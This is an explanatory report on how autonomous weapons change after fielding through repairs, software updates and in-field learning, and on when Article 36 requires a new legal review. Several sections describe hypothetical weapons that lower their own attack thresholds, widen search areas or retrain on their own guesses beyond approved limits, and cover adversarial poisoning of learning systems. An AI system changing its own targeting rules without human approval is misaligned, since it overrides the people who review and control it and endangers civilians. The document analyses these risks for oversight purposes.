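# Human Control over Maintenance, Software Updates and Self-Modification in Autonomous Weapons

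## How a weapon can change after it enters service

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example is the close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun on warships that shoots at incoming missiles. Because the crew may have only seconds to react, they can set the gun to track and fire by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. Such a weapon changes after delivery as technicians repair it and engineers update its software. Some designs would go further and let the weapon alter its own programming during use.

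The version of a weapon that is fired may differ from the one that militaries tested and lawyers reviewed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into military systems, identifies the risk that an update, retraining or continuous learning in the field could change a system's behavior after its legal review, so that "the reviewed system is no longer the system in use." How much control people keep depends on who decides on each change and whether anyone can test the result before the weapon returns to service.

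### The weapon, its crew and the law

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the definition the standard view and find that the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use it with small variations. It is broad enough to include machines with no artificial intelligence, such as land mines. It does not require a weapon to learn, and Lundgren and Wood argue that it should not, because a definition that required self-learning would make nearly every autonomous weapon unlawful before any debate began.

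Militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always with an operator who can step in, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Loitering munitions, small aircraft that carry a warhead, circle over an area and dive on a target, fit that pattern less well. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) named them as the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets autonomously. The ICRC now counts them among the developments that are widening the range of targets autonomous weapons are used against and the situations they are used in.

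A loitering munition that hunts tanks might have a propeller, a camera in the nose and a small warhead. Its crew sets the mission parameters, which are the limits for one flight. These might let it search a box ten kilometers on a side for forty minutes and make one attack, against tanks only. If the software finds a tank, the munition dives and explodes. If not, it flies home and can fly again another day.

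International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds the crew and their commander. The principle of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rules on precautions require them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

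At launch, though, the crew do not know which tank the munition will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that they must judge in advance every strike that could happen, over the whole area and the whole flight. They can do that only if they know how the munition behaves, and a change to the munition can make their knowledge out of date. (States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also owe a legal review of any new weapon, under the treaty's Article 36.)

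### How the munition recognizes a tank

Automatic target recognition has existed since the 1970s. Engineers can write the rules for it by hand, but a tank seen from above, half in shadow, is hard to describe in rules. Machine learning gets around this by extracting statistical patterns from examples, as SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) explains. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.)

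The imaginary munition's recognizer is a program that uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an image into a confidence score between 0 and 1. To train it, people collect many thousands of aerial images and label each one "tank" or "not a tank." A training procedure repeatedly compares the recognizer's scores with the labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, until the scores mostly agree with the labels. The score is s = f(x, θ), where x is the image and θ is the full set of parameters. The munition may attack only if s ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that people choose.

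The choice of threshold strongly affects what the recognizer identifies as a tank. Suppose engineers test it on 1,000 new images of tanks and 1,000 of tractors. With a threshold of 0.9, it might identify 850 of the tanks and mistake 8 tractors for tanks. With a threshold of 0.7, it might identify 950 of the tanks but mistake 60 tractors for tanks. The trained program is the same in both cases, and only one number in a settings file has changed.

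A high confidence score does not prove that image-recognition software is right. SIPRI cites experiments in which the software reported more than 99 percent confidence that it had found a familiar object in images that were meaningless to people. In another experiment, changing an image of a lion too slightly for people to notice caused software that had labeled it correctly to label it a library.

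After training, engineers can freeze the model, so its parameters, θ, stay fixed until people replace them. Every munition that carries a copy then gives the same score for the same image. The model can still perform worse in snow than it did in summer tests, because snow changes the images it receives.

### Changes that people make

A weapon in service can change through repair or restart, new data, a retrained model, self-repair, or learning in the field, listed here from most human involvement to least. People made some of these changes under fire during the US Navy's fight against Yemen's Houthi movement in the Red Sea. Defense One (2025) reported that the Houthis launched 170 attacks on US warships over 15 months. Much of the defense relied on Aegis, the combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles.

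Some of that work was plain upkeep. In *Navy League 2025*, Fabey (2025) reports that Navy officials said sustained combat depended on proper maintenance, above all of the Aegis systems. The equivalent for the munition is replacing a cracked lens or restarting the computer. A technician makes the decision, the software stays the same, and a bench test shows whether the part works. But if a replacement camera renders colors or heat differently, the recognizer receives different images, so even a like-for-like repair changes x.

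A weapon can also change when its crew gives it new data, such as a redrawn search box, a shorter flight or the description of a vehicle that the enemy has just brought to the front. Commanders and operators decide on these changes, often with analysts elsewhere. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of US forces in the region, told a conference that the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale had adjusted the radar and their own tactics, with help from headquarters, at least three times in the six to nine hours before the ship came under attack.

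A crew can test such settings in simulation first if there is time, and software can reject entries outside approved limits. But new data can be dangerous even if the program stays the same. For example, the crew might change "tanks only" to "tanks and trucks," using a truck recognizer already on board. The ICRC warns that a weapon aimed at utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Changing one line in a mission file can therefore affect the danger to civilians more than a large rewrite of the navigation code.

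Installing new software or a retrained model is a bigger technical step. If the munition keeps missing tanks in snow, engineers collect winter images, have people label them, train a new θ and freeze it. They then repeat the earlier tests, which is called regression testing, because a model that has improved in snow may have become worse at recognising tractors. People decide at each stage, and because the model is frozen, the munition flies with the same version they tested. The tests cannot cover every scene it will meet.

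A weapon's software can now be updated quickly after it enters service. At an exercise in the fall of 2023, the Navy cut the time needed to update underwater drones' target-detection models from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. During the Red Sea campaign, fixes for Aegis reached the fleet in two weeks to three months, an official told Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks*. An aircraft carrier's strike group tried one set of changes in training before they went out, according to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024). Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that commanders used a feedback loop for quick tactical and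 software updates 55 times in 15 months. This pace leaves less time for testing, and the Navy has responded by automating it. An official told Military Embedded Systems in 2026 that automated tests and virtualized systems supply the data to judge quickly whether an update is ready for a deployed platform.

In this report, the reviewed baseline is the exact version of a weapon that people last tested and legally reviewed. Fitting an identical replacement lens restores the weapon to that baseline. So does a rollback, in which engineers remove a faulty update and reinstall the earlier approved version. Retraining the software on winter images creates a new version, however modest the improvement, and the old test results do not automatically apply to it. Installing the retrained software may look the same as a rollback to the mechanic doing the work.

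### Changes that the weapon makes

Suppose the munition's image processor overheats twenty minutes into the flight and the scores begin to fluctuate. No technician can reach it, and jamming may have cut the radio link. A self-repairing munition would carry a spare processor and switch to it.

Nyagudi (2014), in *Tackling the "Gremlins Paradox"*, sketched how an autonomous weapon might repair itself. Nyagudi, an independent researcher in Nairobi, was concerned with "chronic performance problems," the slow decay that makes a computer run well after start-up but badly after days of use. In a weapon, this could lead to a faulty target identification. A year earlier, in *Post-Westgate SWAT*, Nyagudi (2013) had proposed isolating autonomous weapons from mainstream networks to keep hackers out. Data would flow only from the weapon to its command center, and nobody could reset the weapon remotely,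 so it would have to repair itself.

In the 2014 design, the weapon replaces and restores faulty components without human involvement at any stage. Its mission software runs as virtual machines, programs that act like separate computers and can move from one piece of hardware to another. Diagnostic programs look for faults and send their readings to an "integrity module," which assesses whether a component's data are still valid. A "confidence module" then picks the component to use and shifts the work to a healthy backup without a pause (a "hot swap"). The faulty component goes on a blacklist, reboots, reconfigures and goes through an automatic test. It returns to the pool of spares once the weapon has re-certified it.

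This self-published concept paper offers a schematic but no code or experiment, and Nyagudi writes that the necessary techniques exist but are not yet used together. Re-certification is the doubtful step. Nyagudi points out that these faults can also affect the tools meant to find them, and passing a test run by a faulty tool proves very little. "Certified" here also means less than it does when an accountable official signs for a weapon.

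A munition that repairs itself can remain under human control if its designers decide in advance which swaps it may make. If the spare is an identical copy, the swap restores the reviewed baseline. If the spare is a simpler recognizer for emergencies, the munition becomes a different version, but one that engineers could have tested on the ground. The number of versions to test grows quickly, since ten components with one alternative each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Engineers can still list all of these, but if the weapon may also reconfigure parts in ways that nobody listed, advance testing no longer covers every configuration it might fly in.

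In-field learning removes the list altogether. Suppose the munition returns without attacking and then adjusts its own θ using the images from that flight. Nobody has labeled the images, so the software labels them from its own scores and counts anything above 0.5 as a tank. A tractor that scored 0.85 was not attacked during the flight, because the attack threshold was 0.9. In training, however, it counts as a tank. This shifts the parameters slightly toward scoring tractors as tanks, and on the next flight a similar tractor scores 0.91, enough for an attack. The software could go further and rewrite its own rules. After several flights without a target, it might lower τ from 0.9 to 0.8 or extend the search beyond the box. Both the learning and the rule changes are self-modification, a change to the weapon's software, learned parameters or task limits that no person has approved.

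Ordinary adjustment in flight, such as correcting for wind or updating the estimated position of a moving tank, changes some values in a munition's memory but not the rules that turn those values into action.

People decide that a weapon may learn, and they can test the starting version and the learning procedure and limit how far the parameters may move. But they cannot test the version that will attack before launch, because it does not exist yet. Munitions that start out identical may also become different from one another after flying over different valleys. Lundgren and Wood think that such systems almost certainly could not pass the testing that militaries require, and the ICRC wants a new legal review whenever learning affects how a weapon selects or engages targets.

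### Does any fielded weapon modify itself?

Judging from public sources, weapons in service probably do not change their targeting by learning after deployment, but the evidence is thin. In 2017 SIPRI found that the use of machine learning in weapons had not gone beyond experimental research. That finding is out of date for machine learning in general, but less so for learning after deployment. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the narrow AI systems the Pentagon has fielded for years do one task and "stay fixed," but this is a passing remark in a commentary about generative AI, not an inventory of weapons.

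GIGA, a German research institute, states that machine-learning systems "evolve unpredictably during deployment." This is too strong as a general statement, since a frozen model does not evolve. Showing that it holds for weapons now in use would require a documented change in a named weapon.

Advertising can make it harder to tell whether a weapon modifies itself. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) claims that the Aegis system "learns from every mission," but it describes a process in which people install a retrained model. Crews download mission data, specialists ashore analyze them with AI tools, and the results go into new "weights" files within hours, where this once took weeks. The same text also mentions built-in algorithms that continually improve, and it leaves unclear how much learning already happens aboard. Lockheed Martin and the Navy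 plan to move the processing onto the ships, with learning in almost real time. Whether this would amount to self-modification depends more on whether someone must still approve the new weights than on where the processing happens.

Some systems closely related to weapons are also being designed to learn after delivery. In a release published by Soldier Systems, *NestAI to Bring Adaptive AI into Electronic Warfare Platforms* (2026), the Swedish arms maker Saab and the company NestAI announced electronic-warfare sensors that will keep learning from operational data. The companies did not explain who, if anyone, will approve what the sensors learn. In August 2026, the firm MixMode said that the Pentagon had cleared its network-defense software for use. This software continuously rebuilds its model of normal behavior. Neither product selects targets for attack, and a false alarm on a computer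 network does far less harm than a munition that mistakes a tractor for a target.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude about such changes. The admiral who told Navy Times about the Aegis changes in the Red Sea praised a "significant increase in capability" but, for security reasons, would not say what had changed.

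## Article 36: when a changed weapon needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires each member state to review the legality of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare." More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The article does not mention updates, so whether a munition with retrained software needs another legal review depends on what "new" means.

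### What a review involves

The duty begins before the weapon exists, because it covers "study, development, acquisition or adoption." At each stage, the state must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances." Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, expects a light check of an early idea and a more intensive one during development. The last check, before the weapon enters service, can be shorter if the earlier ones went well.

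A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review. The ICRC's *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) warns buyers not to rely on the seller's opinion or another state's findings. By the same logic, if a manufacturer sends the same new software to several countries that use its munition, each country has to decide for itself whether the software needs a review.

Article 36 lets states choose their own review procedure. Some use a committee and others a single senior lawyer. Lawand thinks the article implies a standing procedure, while Buchan thinks a state may convene reviewers as needed, or even leave the review to a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts this would work for AI, since the reviewer has to understand how engineers trained and tested the system, and the engineers may be far away. The findings do not always bind the military. One committee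 described by SIPRI (2017) only gives advice, although its superiors usually follow it.

Reviewers first look for a rule against that particular kind of weapon, such as the treaty ban on blinding lasers. If they find none, they apply the general rules, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, or that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. For autonomous weapons, *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) adds distinction, proportionality and precautions, the rules that a commander normally applies at the time of an attack. Where no other rule applies, Lawand would also have reviewers consider "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience," two phrases from a treaty passage called the Martens Clause. Buchan regards the clause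 as a guide to interpreting the law rather than a separate test.

The evidence includes a technical description, performance data and studies of the weapon's effects on health and the environment. Reviewers judge the normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. They can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it works. Such a checklist is based on test results from one version, so an update can make it wrong.

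### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not joined Additional Protocol I, though China, Russia, Britain and France have. Buchan knows of only two states outside the protocol that review their weapons, the United States and Israel. The US Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) covers any intended development, procurement or fielding of a weapon, including cyber weapons.

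There is disagreement over whether states outside Additional Protocol I must review new weapons. A practice becomes customary international law, which binds states regardless of treaties, when states generally follow it and accept it as law. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but says it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel praises legal reviews but does not call them a customary duty.

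Lawand writes that the duty "arguably" binds every state, because no state may use an unlawful weapon and each therefore needs to find out whether a new weapon is lawful. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, published online in the ICRC's journal in 2017, argues more firmly that Article 36 only wrote down an existing customary duty to carry out legal rules in good faith. The formal reviews that Sweden and the United States had set up by 1974, three years before the Protocol, support this view.

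Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 states that review their weapons, taken from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist. Even allowing for states that review in secret, most states that agreed by treaty to review their weapons appear not to. Such low compliance is poor evidence of a general practice that also binds states that never agreed to it.

Buchan finds a narrower duty to review weapons in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law and is also customary law. A state cannot meet that obligation if it fields weapons without checking them. This duty applies only before fielding and covers only humanitarian law, whereas Article 36 applies from the study stage and also covers human rights and environmental law. Buchan's argument is the more convincing because it does not depend on how many states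 run a review office. It also extends easily to updates, since new software can make a lawful weapon unlawful to field.

### What makes a weapon "new"

The Protocol does not define "new". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, a weapon can be new to a state without being technically new, so a forty-year-old missile is new to a country buying it for the first time. This resolves the question for second-hand weapons, but not for weapons that a state already owns and has altered.

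Lawand's guide calls for a review of an existing weapon whose function changes, and of any weapon that passed an earlier review and "is subsequently modified." It sets no minimum size for the modification, so read literally it includes cosmetic changes. The guide also calls for another review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, or when a state joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality, both of which can happen without any change to the weapon itself. A later ICRC factsheet also includes modified weapons without setting a threshold. Boulanin, writing after a seminar with officials from six states, does set a threshold, saying that a modification to a weapon's design or use should trigger a review if it might affect the weapon's capability and effect.

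National rules differ in the same way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) states that a further review will follow any change in a system's use or capability. The Australian Department of Defence's *AG7* (2020) requires a legal review of any "new or materially modified" weapon before it enters service, and a 2005 Australian instruction required vetting of every proposed field modification. The US Air Force's 1994 instruction requires weapons that the service has modified to be reviewed before they are used in a conflict. Norway reassesses a weapon if circumstances change significantly, and Belgium sends one back to its committee when relevant new information emerges.

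As written, the British and US Air Force rules cover more changes than the Australian and Norwegian ones, which depend on the words "materially" and "significantly." It is hard to tell how much the rules differ in practice, because none of them sets a numerical threshold for how large a change must be to require a review.

Buchan sides with the qualified rules and treats an existing weapon as new if it has undergone a "material change," which reviewers have to judge case by case. For example, software that guards a state's own networks needs a new review if programmers alter it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone that engineers make smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. Buchan therefore rejects continuous review of AI weapons throughout their service life, which some scholars favor and Australia's 2024 guide adopts for autonomous weapons.

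For targeting software the threshold may be lower. Pump Court Chambers, a group of English barristers, argues that a system can count as new for legal purposes if an update changes how it selects or engages targets, or if it is used in a different environment or against different targets. They concede that nobody has settled how much change is enough. They are writing for arms manufacturers, whom they invite to seek their advice, so they have a commercial reason to expect many reviews. But their argument is sound. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon have to judge whether it can attack lawful targets and spare everyone else. That depends largely on the selection software, so if the software changes, the reviewers' evidence is about a different weapon.

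### The case for a narrower reading

On a narrower reading, a state must review a weapon only when it obtains one it did not have before, not when it updates one already in service. The wording gives this some support, since modification is not among the four activities Article 36 names, and the drafters could easily have added it. The 1987 commentary also explains "new" from the point of view of a state acquiring a weapon.

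The law would still apply to a munition running an unreviewed update, because the rules on precautions bind the commander who launches it, whichever software version is on board.

The best argument for the narrower reading is practical. Few countries have enough lawyers and engineers to review a weapon as often as the US Navy made changes in the Red Sea, about once every eight days, so the reviews would either hold up the updates or become a formality. Delays can also get people killed. If engineers have fixed a fault that makes the munition misidentify tractors as tanks, crews must fly the faulty version or go without the weapon until the lawyers approve the fix.

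This is a good reason to exempt small repairs, but not every update. "Development" can describe work on an existing weapon as naturally as work on a new one. If updates never required a new review, a state could get approval for a munition that targets tanks and then change only its software to turn it into one that the reviewers would have rejected. Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare, so a new use of an old weapon may fall under it even on the narrower reading. Published practice in Britain and Australia also goes against the narrower reading, although a state may choose to do more than the law requires.

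A quick legal check of every update, with a full review of the few that affect targeting or use, would answer most of the practical objection.

### Four updates to one munition

Suppose reviewers have approved the loitering munition from the previous section for use against tanks, in flights of up to forty minutes, based on summer tests.

The first update corrects the charging software because batteries have been failing early. Flights stay at forty minutes and the munition behaves as before, so only the most literal reading of Lawand's guide would require a new review. Buchan's example of a lighter drone is less simple when applied to a loitering munition, since saving fuel can mean staying in the air longer. If crews may now search for sixty minutes, the munition will pass more vehicles, and its crew must foresee more possible strikes. Under the British rule, that would be a change in capability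 and require a new review.

Whether a new map calls for a review depends on how the weapon uses it. Buchan does not count AI systems that map terrain or help aircraft navigate as means of warfare, but does treat software as part of a weapon if it is critical to an attack. A map inside a munition can be critical in this way. If the munition uses the map only to navigate, a terrain correction does not call for a review. If the map also marks hospitals that the munition must avoid, it helps determine what the munition attacks. Reviewers could approve the process for adding and correcting hospitals once, so that crews would not need new approval every week. A new map format that dropped the hospital markings would be a change to the weapon.

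The recognizer retrained on winter images is the hardest of the four cases. Its purpose is the same, so arguably nothing material has changed, but it can now do something it could not do before, and it selects targets with new parameters. An engineer can usually point to the lines that changed in an ordinary software fix, but retraining may alter every parameter, and nobody can tell from the new values how the recognizer's behavior has changed. Buchan warns that a system's success at distinguishing civilians in tests "may be more luck than judgement" if experts cannot explain it.

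Flying in snow also takes the munition outside the conditions the reviewers considered. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) reports that Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told a Geneva event that year that autonomy works only within a system's "design space" and soon becomes unpredictable outside it. So the army would have reason to consult its lawyers about winter flights even if it had kept the old recognizer.

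The sensible course is to send the reviewers test results every time the recognizer is retrained. If the new version makes no more mistakes than the approved one in summer and few enough in snow, the reviewers may need only to confirm the approval and extend it to winter. They cannot know this without the results, and if the engineers alone decide which changes are material, the reviewers may never hear of the update. Lawand recommends requiring any office that modifies a weapon to notify the reviewers, and suggests letting reviewers open a case on their own initiative, as they can in Norway and Sweden.

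If reviewers considered only tanks, all of the published tests require a new review when the army adds trucks to the target list. The army needs that review before any crew may select trucks. Buchan distinguishes a method of warfare, the general way a force uses a weapon, from the tactics soldiers choose on the battlefield. If reviewers tested the truck recognizer at the start and approved it for open desert, a crew that switches it on for one desert flight is making a tactical choice within that approval.

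### How small changes add up

A state could replace "materially" with a number. Suppose the approved version's recognizer mistakes 0.8 percent of tractors for tanks, and the state requires a new review if an update raises this misidentification rate by one percentage point or more.

The first update raises the rate by half a point, from 0.8 to 1.3 percent, so the engineers install it without a review. The second raises it to 1.8 percent, again half a point above the previous version. After ten such updates the rate is 5.8 percent, five points above the original, and nobody has reviewed any of them.

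The misidentification rate, p, applies to each tractor, so the risk over a whole flight is higher. If the munition passes 50 tractors and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a tank is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. This is about 33 percent with the approved version and 95 percent with the tenth update.

The remedy is to compare each update with the baseline, meaning the last version that passed review, instead of with the previous update. The second update is then one percentage point above the baseline and triggers a review. If the reviewers approve it, 1.8 percent becomes the new baseline, and the next review comes at the fourth update. Ten updates would lead to five reviews. Lenient reviewers could still let the rate climb to 5.8 percent one point at a time, so a careful state would also cap the total rise since the first approval.

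Pump Court Chambers advises developers to keep logs of what changed between releases. In this example, such a log would contain ten small increases and no large one, so the developer should also record how much each release differs from the reviewed baseline.

Small increases are also hard to detect. If engineers test each version on 1,000 new images of tractors, chance will typically make two results differ by almost half a point, so an honest engineer could dismiss each of the ten increases as bad luck. With 20,000 images, the typical chance difference falls to about a tenth of a point. Even then, a recognizer that has become no worse with tractors may have become much worse with buses, which a test on tractors alone would not show.

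### Why few reviews become public

Lawand finds that states have no duty to disclose the findings of their reviews, even to other parties, although parties must share their review procedures with one another. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, explains that states regard confidentiality as important for keeping a military advantage. For example, a review of the munition might record that it misses tanks in snow, which an enemy could exploit.

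Some states do allow public access to their weapon reviews. Most US review reports were unclassified and open to freedom of information requests, according to a 2001 presentation that Lawand cites. Sweden, Belgium and Australia also apply their public access laws to reviews, but can withhold information that affects national security.

No international body checks whether states comply. Buchan writes that secrecy can lead to uneven reviews and to doubts about whether states carry them out at all. Those doubts have some basis. The group Article 36 reported that in 2011 the British minister Nick Harvey apologized after citing a legal review of depleted uranium munitions that had never taken place. Harvey called it an error made in good faith and ordered officials to carry out the review.

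Those munitions were already controversial because people feared their long-term effects on health. A software update attracts far less attention. Outsiders usually do not know that it exists, let alone which version the reviewers approved, so they cannot tell a state that reviews every change to a recognizer from one that reviews none.

France has recommended that states exchange information about their review procedures and agree on best practices. This would make it easier to see which states have a procedure, but not whether they follow it. *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (The Conversation, March 2026) welcomes Australia's commitment to review AI in weapons, but judges that the policy reads more like a statement of intent. States could disclose more without helping an enemy. For example, they could publish the threshold at which an update needs a review and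 the number of updates that cross it each year.

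## Weapons that keep learning in the field

When people install an update, engineers know the weapon has changed, and reviewers can ask for tests of the new version. A weapon that learns in the field changes itself, possibly many times in one flight, and people may discover what it has learned only when it attacks. No such weapon has been documented in service, so the evidence comes from experiments on other machines and from legal argument.

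### How a munition would learn

Suppose a loitering munition is allowed to adjust its tank recognizer during flight. It observes a vehicle and scores the image. Nobody is there to label the image, so the software uses its own prediction as the label, which engineers call a pseudo-label. It then changes the recognizer's parameters to bring the score closer to that label. The next vehicle gets a different score than it would have before the update, and that difference can decide whether the munition attacks.

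The parameter change follows the basic rule of ordinary training:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of parameters, before and after the change. L is the error, a number that grows as the score moves away from the label. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the error would rise if each parameter rose slightly. Subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The learning rate, η, is a positive number that people choose to set the size of the step.

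A toy recognizer with one parameter, θ, gives a certain tractor a tank score of s = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If θ is 1.73, the score is 0.85. For a standard measure of error, the gradient is the score minus the label. The software has wrongly labeled the tractor a tank, which counts as 1, so the gradient is 0.85 − 1 = −0.15. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises to 1.88 and the score to 0.87. After four such tractors, the score passes the attack threshold of 0.9. If a person had labeled the first image "not a tank," which counts as 0, one step would have cut the score to 0.71. With a learning rate of 0.1, the software's labels still push the score past the threshold, but it takes 38 tractors instead of four.

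### Wrong feedback

A model can become more accurate by learning from its own predictions. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, degraded by noise, blur, weather and digital faults. A frozen model misidentified 55.8 percent of them, compared with 38.1 percent for a model that kept learning from its own predictions.

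The next test used a lopsided stream of images, in which 50 of the 1,000 kinds made up about 84 percent of the images and the dominant kinds changed along the way. With fast learning, two of three runs collapsed, and the average error across the three was 86.8 percent, compared with 47.5 percent with slow learning. In a collapse, the model learns from its early mistakes as if they were correct labels, which leads to more of the same mistakes, until it uses only a few of its categories. A munition would meet lopsided data all the time, since it might pass 50 tractors for every tank.

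Amar and Lindenbaum prevented the collapse by adjusting recent labels so that each category received an equal share. This kept every fast run stable, with an average error of 48.1 percent. But a munition over farmland has only two categories, and equal shares would push the software to label half the vehicles as tanks. The method also accepts a more realistic share, but a crew that sends a munition to look for tanks usually does not know what that share is.

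Another remedy is to learn only from confident predictions. *FogTTA* (2026), on an object detector that adapts to fog, describes how a high confidence threshold discards correct labels, while a low one admits false labels that amplify errors. A threshold of 0.95 would have kept the tractor that scored 0.85 out of the training data. But it would have admitted a tractor that scored 0.96, and the munition would have become even more confident in that mistake.

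### Forgetting

Even when the labels are correct, new learning can overwrite the parameters that an older skill depends on, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. *EqC* (2026) gives an example with robots that stacked blocks successfully 96.7 percent of the time. After the robots trained on cups, which they had never managed to stack, their success rate rose to 35 percent with cups but fell to 60 percent with blocks. Further training aimed at the weakened skills raised the success rate with blocks to 95 percent.

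An experiment closer to military use, with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested programs that identify radar signals. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) divided 54 waveforms from four public datasets into ten groups. The program had to learn the groups one after another and then identify signals from all ten. The researchers compared 18 learning methods, running each six times with the groups in different orders. In the stricter version of the test, the program trained on each signal only once, as it would if a receiver could not store everything it intercepted.

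The two reference points are plain fine-tuning, which trains on each new group without protecting the old ones, and joint training, which uses all the data so far. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed and false identifications.

| Training method, one pass through the data | Program knows which group a signal belongs to | Program does not know |
|---|---|---|
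| Plain fine-tuning | 21.2 | 0.4 |
| Best of the existing methods | 62.8 | 38.4 |
| Joint training | 68.1 | 69.8 |

The right-hand column is closer to war, because a system that detects an enemy radar isn't told which group the signal belongs to. Joint training did well there, so the loss came from learning the 54 waveforms in sequence rather than from their number. The best methods used replay, which means keeping some old signals and mixing them into the new training. Rabie and colleagues combined the most useful parts of several methods and raised the best scores to 66.2 and 41.1. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar pattern with real robots on ten tasks, where plain fine-tuning caused severe forgetting and replay largely prevented it.

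The 5,120 old signals took up only about 20 megabytes, so storage is not the obstacle. But the radar experiment was easier than learning in the field, because every new signal had a correct label, the program knew when a waveform was new, and most of the signals were computer-generated. A munition learning from its own guesses would probably do worse, and there would be no regression test during the flight to show what it had forgotten.

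### Deception

An enemy can also interfere with what a weapon learns. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) ran 4,480 simulations with small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Tampering with the data in a single round of training could make a program learn badly in that round or a later one, even when the later data were clean. In some cases, the program also forgot what it had learned in earlier rounds. A test right after the tampered round can miss damage that appears only later.

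The simulated attacker could alter the training data directly, and the attacks' success depended on the learning method. An enemy on the ground can't reach a munition's memory this way, but controls much of what its camera records. An army may lose one munition when a decoy fools a recognizer that has stopped learning, but if the recognizer learns from the decoy, the mistake can carry over into later flights.

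### Can lawyers review a weapon that keeps changing?

*Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (McFarland and Assaad, 2023) examines how learning in the field affects the review that Article 36 requires. Reviewers have to judge behavior that the weapon has not learned yet, and its targeting must still meet their standard of accuracy after it learns. It may also be impossible to understand why the software behaves as it does.

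On a plain reading, Article 36 would require reviewers to assess, before deployment, everything the weapon could learn. McFarland and Assaad think this may be impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. Many lawyers and engineers therefore favor repeated reviews in the field. McFarland and Assaad see no problem with treating a weapon that has changed itself as modified, and therefore "new," but they are concerned about the timing. Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, and a review held after the weapon has learned may not happen until after it has attacked.

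They answer that each review must cover the weapon's present behavior and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. Field reviews satisfy Article 36 only if reviewers are sufficiently confident that every behavior the weapon could show in that time is lawful. Otherwise the weapon could act unlawfully before anyone had reviewed the new behavior.

They derive a review schedule from this. The more a weapon can learn, and the greater the legal risk of what it learns, the sooner its next review must come. Designers must restrict the learning so that the schedule holds. McFarland and Assaad also distinguish optimizing an existing behavior from acquiring a new one. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target is optimizing, and needs no further review as long as the risk of unlawful harm does not rise. A weapon that learns to attack closer to civilians than the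 first review assumed would need a new review. They also discuss weapons that report their own changes, and encourage states to share their review methods.

They are right about the timing, and other proposals do not fully deal with it. *Law at the Speed of AI*, which leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, proposes registering the exact state of the model that passed review and revoking a system's authorization after an unapproved learning update. But this scheme would detect the update only at the next verification, and a munition could learn and attack before then. Checking the model before every launch would catch learning between flights but not during them.

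The condition that R lies inside L is harder to meet than the discussion of schedules suggests. Designers can cap how far each parameter may move from its reviewed value, but in the one-parameter example, a move of 0.5 is enough to raise the tractor's score from 0.85 to 0.90. In a recognizer with millions of parameters, nobody can tell from such a cap which vehicles might cross the threshold. To list everything the weapon might learn in a month, reviewers would have to do much of the advance assessment that McFarland and Assaad consider infeasible.

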